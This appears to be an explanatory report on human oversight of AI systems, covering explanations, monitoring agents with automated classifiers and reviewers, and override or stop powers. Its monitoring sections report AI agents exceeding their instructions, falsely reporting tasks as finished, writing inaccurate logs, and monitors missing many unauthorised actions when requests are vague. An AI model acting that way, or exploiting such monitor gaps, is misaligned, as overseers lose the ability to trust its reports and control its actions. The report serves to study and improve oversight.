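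In a larger experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose real cases of respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which parts of the X-ray had mattered. The researchers also trained models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Advice from these models cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, a sign of age, but did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. To catch this kind of flaw, an overseer has to understand both what the explanation shows and why it is a bad reason for the output.

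Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than either people or the AI system alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI system gave explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations.

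### What later experiments found

Later experiments have tested explanations written by language models, which read like a colleague's advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

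None of the explanation styles changed accuracy significantly. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of this extra reliance occurred when the model was wrong, which would have offset any gain from following its correct predictions.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. In one experiment, 27 people solved each visual puzzle alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation, but their confidence rose only then.

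A separate experiment, using logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, had a very different result. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer still answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time. With an explanation from ChatGPT-5, this rose to 47.5 per cent. Explanations also made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was right, raising agreement from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent. Overall, people who saw explanations answered 72.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the AI alone. The explanations thus increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, as useful explanations should, but each group had only 20 people, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

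A likely reason for the contrast is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the question, step by step. In a visual puzzle, the explanation describes patterns that the reader may not be able to see, and in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, no reasoning about a table of facts could establish whether a student had passed. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) similarly argues that explanations are useful when they tie an output to concrete things people can inspect. By this standard, a good explanation for a housing officer would name the payslip on which the agent found the bonus and show how the bonus entered the calculation.

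In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to find and correct the model's errors.

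Their figures only partly support that account. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time. Without it, they did so 25.0 or 30.6 per cent of the time, depending on whether the model's brief accompanying text was correct. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases against 75), so some of the gain may have come from better advice. The advantage remained when the researchers controlled for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. The clearest finding about errors is that when radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, they followed a wrong top suggestion in 63 to 80 per cent of cases.

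An average gain in a trial also does not guarantee that explanations will help the officer on duty. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of foetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not statistically significant in such a small group. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without, and the researchers could not predict which ones from what they knew about them beforehand.

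People may need practice to use explanations well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Participants learned the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 studies. Where people received explanations without this feedback, the combination of human and AI clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (an effect of −0.31 standard deviations). With both explanations and feedback, the estimated effect was positive (0.3), but its uncertainty range included zero.

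This is a correlation across studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. In Marusich and colleagues' study, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, but explanations still did not improve their accuracy. Feedback may help only if the explanation contains something that people can learn to recognise as a warning sign. Feedback in a housing office would also be poor, because an officer learns that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later, and never hears about the people who gave up.

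Another approach is to give people evidence outside the explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), links to sources reduced reliance on a language model's incorrect answers and increased it on correct ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also served as a warning. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in studies of this kind inspected the sources. If links can reassure readers who don't inspect the sources, a system that cites irrelevant documents may gain unearned trust.

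Overseers often want a global explanation that covers a system's reliability more than its mechanism. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had small groups of psychologists and computer scientists check an AI system that graded student tests. Many started by checking every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to understand the system's strengths and weaknesses so that they could look for errors where it was likely to make them. EDPS makes the related criticism that existing tools typically clarify routine decisions but may not reveal a model's limits in unusual cases.

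### Do organisations owe people an explanation?

The EDPS doubts that explanations improve oversight but insists that deployers give them to affected people, in enough detail for those people to understand, review and challenge a decision. These positions are compatible because overseeing a system and challenging its decisions are different tasks done by different people.

The argument for a duty to explain is roughly that an organisation imposing a loss on someone owes them a fair chance to show that it has made a mistake. They can't do this without knowing which facts and rules led to the decision, so the organisation owes them an explanation even if the law doesn't require one.

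The experiments on error detection do not refute this argument, because their participants judged puzzles, strangers and hypothetical patients, whereas the loan applicant is the person best placed to know how many payments she missed. Under this argument, she needs a faithful account of her own case that includes the values the lender used. A heatmap, a general description of the technology or a plausible story would not fulfil the duty.

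Critics reply that reliability matters more. A patient can reasonably take a drug whose mechanism nobody understands if trials have shown that it works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects such arguments from the medical literature, including the argument that clinicians need no in-depth explanation of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. Nicolson and colleagues quote the similar view that rigorous validation is "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability".

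This argument is persuasive as advice about where to spend money on safety. If a hospital can either add heatmaps to a model or test it on its own patients, the evidence favours testing. The argument is weaker as a reply to the loan applicant, because reliability is measured across many cases. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time is still wrong about 2 people in 100, and high average accuracy doesn't resolve their complaints. Validating a model also doesn't correct the facts that an organisation feeds into it. The lender's formula could predict repayment perfectly from accurate records and still refuse her because a clerk entered one payment wrongly.

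Some errors can be corrected without an explanation. A defender of the reliability view could argue that the applicant only needs a second decision, which an official could make by recalculating her application from the original documents. This would often work, but the official might use the same faulty record and reach the same result. She would also have to decide whether to appeal without knowing if she had grounds. An explanation lets her bring the one bank statement that matters, and it spares other applicants from hopeless appeals.

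Another objection is that requiring explanations does not provide control. The applicant succeeded because the lender agreed to correct its record, whereas the housing-benefit claimant's clerk agreed with her but could not change the result. Explanations may even make things worse, since the EDPS warns that coherent reasons can make a flawed or biased model seem legitimate. They can also leave people with little time or confidence to find the errors themselves.

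Supporters of a duty to explain can accept most of this. They argue that people need an explanation to contest a decision, without claiming that the contest will succeed. The objection implies that people also need someone with the power to change the result, and that the organisation must look for its own errors even if nobody complains. The objection is stronger against a lawmaker who offers explanations instead of these safeguards.

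The remaining disagreement is over whether explainable systems are less accurate. If they were much less accurate, a duty to explain would protect the people who contest decisions at the expense of everyone else, including those who receive a wrong decision and never notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as more complex ones, so a lender may not have to choose between accuracy and explanation. A housing office has a harder problem, because a short formula can't extract information from a lease. It could still use a language model to extract the figures from the documents and ordinary software to apply the published benefit rules to them. The claimant could then check each figure against her own papers, and the explanation of how those figures led to a refusal would match the actual calculation.

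## Monitoring: detecting what a system does

The lender's formula refused seasonal workers too often, but nobody could have seen this from a single refusal letter. Somebody had to collect and compare the results of many applications. This is one form of monitoring, which means observing a system's behaviour or effects to detect problems.

### What to watch, and who watches it

Staff in the housing office could check single outputs, such as a refusal letter. They could follow the agent's actions as it works, including which files it opens and which account it pays. They could measure overall outcomes, such as the share of refusals that are wrong. They could also look for drift, a gradual change in how well a system performs. Drift can occur even if nobody changes the software, for example when landlords adopt a new form of lease that the agent misreads.

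Watching only one of these leaves gaps. A reviewer cannot tell from a correct refusal letter that the agent opened a neighbour's file along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that tests before release cannot cover every sequence of actions, so somebody has to assess agents while they run. But watching actions one at a time would not have exposed the lender's formula, because every refusal followed the same rule.

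*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six things to monitor: whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. The paper draws on a literature review and on workshops that the US standards agency NIST held with government and outside experts.

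The watcher can be a person, such as the overseer, or an automated monitor, which is software that checks another system's behaviour. It may be a simple rule, a statistical model or a second language model. Auditors usually come in later and depend heavily on the records the organisation has kept.

Logging means keeping records, and monitoring also requires someone to examine them. A city could store every action its agent takes for ten years and detect nothing if nobody reads the records. Logs can also be wrong, especially when the agent writes them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who ordered a meal through an agent that controls a web browser. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. To check payments, a housing office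 should therefore use the bank's records as well as the agent's log.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a watcher decides from imperfect evidence whether something is wrong. An alarm is a hit if the action is harmful and a false alarm if it is harmless. Silence is a miss if the action is harmful and a correct rejection if it is harmless. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are hits.

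Suppose an automated monitor gives each of the agent's payments a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The city must choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. A threshold of 50 catches more bad payments than a threshold of 90, but also delays more good ones. Moving the threshold can reduce either misses or false alarms, but reducing both requires better evidence.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how large the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures can be. It simulates a monitor that raises an alarm when a software-repair agent keeps returning to the same few steps. With a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3 per cent of failures. With a looser one, it caught 85.2 per cent, and 86.4 per cent of its alarms were real. The paper recommends the strict threshold for resetting an agent automatically, where a false alarm does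 more harm, and the looser one for alerting a person.

### When harm is rare

High precision is much harder to achieve when the harm is rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false alarms (1 per cent of 999,900), so only about 0.9 per cent of its 10,089 alerts are real.

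The monitor is still informative, since an action it flags is about 89 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But a reviewer has to read about 111 false alarms for each real one. Network security analysts have a similar job. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, most of the alerts they sift through are false positives.

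If the staff have time for only 1,000 alerts and pick them at random, they can expect to see about 9 harmful actions. The hit rate therefore falls from 90 per cent for the monitor alone to 9 per cent for the monitor and its reviewers together.

A second-stage filter can help by examining each alert more carefully before a person sees it. Suppose the filter passes on 90 per cent of the real alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alerts and 500 false ones, few enough for the staff to read them all.

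| Arrangement | Alerts that staff read | Harmful actions among them | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, staff read everything | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| One monitor, staff read 1,000 at random | 1,000 | about 9 | 0.9% |
| Monitor and second-stage filter, staff read everything | 581 | 81 | 13.9% |

The filter discards nine real alerts, yet the staff see nine times as many harmful actions as they did when they read at random. The filter can't recover the ten harmful actions that the first monitor missed, so the first monitor should have a low threshold.

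The AI company Anthropic uses a two-stage monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast classifier checks risky actions before they take effect and errs towards blocking them, and a slower one rechecks whatever the first flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. On 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

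Reviewers can also start with the most suspicious cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on false successes, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. A statistical detector placed 72 per cent of the false successes among the 10 per cent of runs it ranked most suspicious, though half of the runs in that group were false alarms. The best language-model judge, which used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, placed only 13 per cent there, only slightly more than the 10 per cent that picking runs at random would have found on average.

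### Why people are poor at watching for rare events

All these arrangements assume that a reviewer who sees a harmful action recognises it. Psychologists have doubted this since the Second World War, when the British air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

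Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Watchers may become less sensitive to the difference between a signal and its background, or they may raise their threshold, demanding more evidence before they report a signal. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which higher thresholds and lapses of attention predicted the decline more consistently than lower sensitivity did. If that is right, changing what reviewers gain or lose by raising an alarm might help, in addition to shorter shifts.

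Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied this research to industrial control rooms. If people can watch effectively for rare faults for only about half an hour, an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

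Bainbridge also argued that a company gives the operator "an impossible task" when it automates a process because a computer can control it better than the operator can, then asks the operator to check the computer. If the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for judging that either.

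Bainbridge's task is impossible mainly when a person has neither the time nor an independent standard of correctness. The argument applies fully to an officer who has to approve the housing agent's decisions as fast as the agent makes them. It applies less to staff who recalculate a few refusals from the payslips and the published rules, because they don't have to keep up with the agent and can check its decisions without relying on it.

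Reliability also makes a system harder to monitor. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes declining vigilance from complacency, in which operators trust a system too much. People who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. An agent that improves from 94 to 99 per cent accuracy makes fewer mistakes, but its overseer may catch a smaller share of them.

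### People who supervise AI agents

Recent experiments with AI agents have found similar weaknesses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the rest. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

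Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Detection still improved from 28 per cent in the first half of the session to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out.

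Displaying an agent's actions more clearly may not be enough to help people catch its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people struggled with the long records that agents produce, so they designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than when they missed one with the old interface.

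The largest comparison of people with an automated monitor comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in which the agent asked permission for its actions. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated monitor blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

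Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Still, the gap is very wide, and the decline over a session fits the older research. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits, so they may pay more attention when the agent asks less often and about something larger.

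### How much a miss rate tells you

A monitor's miss rate depends on the cases used to test it. Anthropic's monitor missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers and 17 per cent of the real cases in which the agent had gone too far. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which the monitor missed 81 per cent of unauthorised actions (115 of 142). That test deliberately used ambiguous instructions and placed permitted targets next to forbidden ones.

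In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated a vague request as the user's consent. For example, "clean up the PR" asks the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but does not clearly authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

Miss rates are also hard to measure in real use. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a monitor called Nous that ran beside an older rule-based system for more than 11 days and 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the older rules had passed and wrongly blocked 4 that they had allowed. The system's developer reviewed a sample of the 157 and judged them to be real problems, but already knew Nous's verdicts.

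Even a perfect review of those disagreements would not give a miss rate, because it would omit harmful calls that both systems allowed. To find those, reviewers have to check calls that neither system flagged. In the example of a million actions, the monitor doesn't flag 989,911, and 10 of those are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 to find one.

Developers therefore plant harmful cases and count how many the monitor catches. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, did this for Anthropic with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the attack sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Planted cases make the measurement practical, but the result depends on how well the testers guess what will go wrong.

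### Watching outcomes over time

Monitoring outcomes involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose the city recalculates 200 refusals a month and raises an alarm if 8 or more are wrong. If 2 per cent of all refusals are wrong, the city expects to find 4 and raises a false alarm in about 5 per cent of months. If the share rises to 6 per cent, the city expects to find 12 and raises the alarm in about 92 per cent of months.

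A smaller city might recalculate only 50 refusals a month and raise an alarm if it finds 3 or more errors. It would have a false alarm in about 8 per cent of months, and only a 58 per cent chance of detecting the same rise in any one month. Combining several months' samples could give a clearer answer, but the agent would go on wrongly refusing people in the meantime.

This method depends on knowing the right answer for each sampled case. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that such answers are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. The housing office can work out an entitlement from documents and rules, but a lender learns whether an applicant repays only after months or years, and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The housing office also needs a baseline, because it can recognise 6 per cent as a rise only if it has already measured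 the 2 per cent.

### An alarm is not a diagnosis or a response

The monthly sample can show that wrongful refusals have tripled, but not why. Someone has to read the wrong decisions and notice that many involve one-off bonuses. Sometimes nobody will find a pattern, particularly when the decisions come from a language model. The city can still pause the agent or send all refusals to caseworkers, since neither step requires a diagnosis. But without one, the city would struggle to repair the agent or know which past claims to reopen.

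Gaube and colleagues separate detecting a cue from interpreting it, and people can fail at either. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Similarly, the simulated monitor for software-repair agents can show that an agent is repeating steps without making progress, but not why. The task might be impossible, a tool might be broken, or the agent might have misunderstood its instructions.

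The response to an alarm also needs planning. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which set up an external advisory group for its 2020 grading algorithm but gave the group no power to change how the algorithm was used. A workable plan specifies who must respond to an alarm and how soon, and gives that person the authority to do so.

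Claude Code responds automatically to what its monitor detects. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action, or ends the process if no user is present. Users did badly at approving actions this way in Anthropic's experiment, although a series of blocks at least gives them a reason to look closely.

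### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm can still come too late. Suppose the city refuses 1,000 claims a month and a fault raises wrongful refusals from 20 to 60. If staff draw their sample at the end of the month and need two weeks to recalculate it, the agent may wrongly refuse about 60 additional people before anyone knows.

Manheim and Homewood's product of coverage, detection and remediation rates does not capture this delay. The product is the same whether an officer corrects a refusal on the same day or three months later. A fuller measure would include the time from the start of a fault to its detection, and from detection to correction. *Automata from Agent Traces* similarly records how far an agent has got through its task when the monitor intervenes.

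The acceptable delay depends on whether people can undo the harm. A monthly check may be enough to find small underpayments, but a monitor meant to prevent an agent from deleting a database has to work before the command runs. Bainbridge argued that when a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

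Automation can also delay detection by hiding a growing fault. Bainbridge described control systems that compensate for a problem until it is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". People can hide faults too. If caseworkers quietly correct the housing agent's mistakes before letters go out, the city's figures will look stable until the caseworkers can't keep up. Counting their corrections would reveal the problem earlier.

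### Monitoring a system also means watching people

One objection is that monitoring an AI system means surveillance of the people who use it. The records of a housing agent, for example, contain payslips, leases and family circumstances. But withholding users' messages from a monitor to protect their privacy can increase false alarms, because an agent's actions may make little sense without the messages that led to them. When Anthropic tested a version of its monitor that received only the agent's actions, that version had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

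Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify a user even after names are removed. They also note that organisations may be unable to share logs containing personal data without consent, which makes outside auditing harder. Fairness checks are also difficult without personal data, because a lender can't compare its errors for seasonal and permanent workers unless it records who is a seasonal worker.

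One proposed limit on monitoring is to report only aggregate patterns, as Anthropic's Clio tool does for conversations with the company's models. Its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail, and say that it cannot definitively determine what a user intended. Aggregate reports are suited to detecting drift or unequal error rates, but they can't be used to stop a single fraudulent payment. Some proposals for monitoring individual cases keep the work entirely inside the organisation that develops or uses the system, with other privacy safeguards. This restricts who sees the data, but outsiders have to trust the organisation's account of what it found.

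Organisations can also ask users for consent to use their data, though this weakens the evidence somewhat. Anthropic compared sessions flagged by its safety systems, using only data from account holders who had agreed to its use. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated monitor. People who share their data may differ from those who don't, and the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work.

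Employers might also want to monitor whether overseers are paying attention. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart signals, typing and cursor movements. Gaze did not reliably predict whether someone would catch a defect, and the physiological measures did not distinguish success from failure at all. The time people spent on a task was much more informative. A housing office could learn more, with less intrusion, by adding a few refusals it knows are wrong to those its officers review and counting how many they catch.

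## Override: the power of people to refuse, reverse or stop

An officer who finds that the housing agent has wrongly refused a claim can change that decision, stop the agent from making more decisions, or both. These are two forms of override: the first corrects an error already made, and the second prevents further ones.

### Six kinds of override

| Kind | In the housing office | What it leaves unsolved |
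|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an output | The agent recommends a refusal, and the officer decides the claim without regard to it | The agent will make the same mistake in the next case |
| Correcting an output | The officer changes a refusal to a grant before the letter goes out | Other claims with the same fault |
| Reversing effects | The officer withdraws a refusal already sent and pays the arrears | Losses that late payment can't repair |
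| Pausing the system | The officer suspends new decisions for a day while staff investigate | Past wrong decisions, and a growing pile of claims |
| Halting in a safe state | The agent completes or undoes the claim it is working on, then stops, while the city keeps paying existing claimants | Past wrong decisions, and the cause of the fault |
| Withdrawing from service | The city gives up the agent, and caseworkers take over | Past wrong decisions, and the need for enough caseworkers |

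A city usually needs more than one kind of override, because stopping the agent doesn't help claimants it has already refused, and correcting their letters doesn't protect the next claimant. The right kind also depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot working beside a person might need a stop button or manual controls. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the person in charge can disregard or overwrite its output and report problems to the provider.

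Reversal works only if somebody can still undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which sometimes discover a fraudulent payment after it has gone through but early enough to reverse it.

### When stopping is dangerous

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A suspected system failure triggered "safety stops" that stranded some passengers on an expressway and led to minor collisions, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police reported no injuries. The Republic reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road,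 with traffic passing on both sides.

Nobody is reported to have ordered these stops, but an overseer could have caused the same danger by pressing a button that froze every car. A better button would bring the cars to a safe state, where they can remain without causing further harm. When a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo robotaxis blocking traffic in December 2025, the US company told its fleet to "pull over and park appropriately" before returning to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

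Even parking can require coordination. Some of the stopped taxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that an operator may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

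A safe state can also stop being safe when people use a system differently. Manheim and Homewood describe a car that pulls over after a fault and waits for instructions. Pulling over works only if somebody notices, which may not happen if the car makes deliveries with no one inside.

An AI agent can cause similar trouble by stopping halfway through a task. Suppose the housing agent moves 500 euros between two budget accounts by subtracting the money from one and then adding it to the other. If an officer stops the agent between these steps, 500 euros is missing from the records. Databases can prevent this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

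A database transaction doesn't cover what the agent does outside the database. If an officer stops the agent after it has recorded a grant and sent the letter but before it has ordered the payment, undoing the database entry won't recall the letter. A safe stop would let the agent finish the claim, or leave a record of the completed steps so that a clerk could finish it. But if the unfinished claim is the harmful one, the officer has to stop the agent immediately and accept some disorder in the records.

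### What an overseer needs besides a button

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. If she lacks any of these, even a button that reliably stops the agent may not protect anyone.

Causal power means that the officer overseeing an AI agent can change the outcome. If the agent sends the day's payments to the bank each morning, pressing the stop button at noon is too late to stop those payments. If managers restart the agent whenever she stops it, she has formal authority but no lasting effect. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". An AI system that resisted a stop request would also take away her causal power.

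Epistemic access means that the person overseeing a system knows enough to recognise the danger and choose a response. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic system that sometimes pushed its nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little information and training, and they hesitated or struggled to override the system in emergencies. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

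Self-control means that an officer can decide what to do and then do it. One who has fallen asleep lacks it, even if she has a working button and would know what to do if awake. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where the work may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. In their view, a worker who reflexively hits the stop button when a robot is about to injure somebody still has self-control.

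An officer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. If her manager judges her by the number of claims processed, she may see the errors and still let the agent run. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after an override may avoid overrides they would find hard to justify. According to the EDPS, people may also fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to have been right.

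Evidence from US courts suggests that such incentives matter. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge might expect less blame for a released defendant's later crime if the algorithm had recommended release.

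The conditions also help determine who deserves blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. By this standard, a city can't fairly blame an officer for harmful payments if the button it gave her could not stop them.

### How much harm occurs before a stop

Even an effective overseer needs time to act. A simple formula estimates the harm done before a stop takes effect:

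Harm before a stop = rate of harmful actions × (detection time + decision time + halting time)

Suppose a fault makes the housing agent send one irreversible payment to the wrong account every two seconds. The officer takes 20 seconds to notice and 8 seconds to decide, and the agent takes 2 seconds to halt. In those 30 seconds, the agent sends 15 wrong payments. At 600 euros each, the city loses 9,000 euros.

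Making the button work instantly would prevent only one of these payments, while an automatic alarm that cut detection time from 20 seconds to 4 would prevent eight. A subtle fault, such as counting one-off bonuses as regular pay, could take weeks to detect, so saving a few seconds elsewhere would make no practical difference.

Decision time can grow quickly when one person supervises several agents. Suppose ten agents develop the fault at once, and one officer takes 8 seconds to decide on each in turn. The last agent runs for 20 + 80 + 2 = 102 seconds and sends 51 wrong payments. Together, the ten agents send 330. A button that stopped them all after one decision would reduce this to 150.

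Waymo had a similar backlog during the San Francisco power cut, although its taxis were waiting for permission to move. They treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests delayed responses, which added to the congestion.

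Manheim and Homewood note that supervision fails when harm occurs faster than a person can understand the situation and react. One solution is to delay the harmful effect. If the housing agent's payments are held for 60 seconds before they go to the bank, all 15 wrong payments will still be in the queue when the agent halts, and the officer can cancel them. However, every claimant has to wait an extra minute. A car can't delay a collision, so it needs an automatic response.

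### How well people use the power

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent a biased AI system from causing discrimination. The experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a game about repaying money, and participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

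Some participants decided alone, while others received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants whether their model took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

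Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory generic model. They followed neither closely, choosing an applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the model graded that applicant two steps higher. Without AI, participants favoured women over men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. They overrode the generic model often enough to have blocked much of its discrimination, but they did not target their overrides at its discriminatory recommendations.

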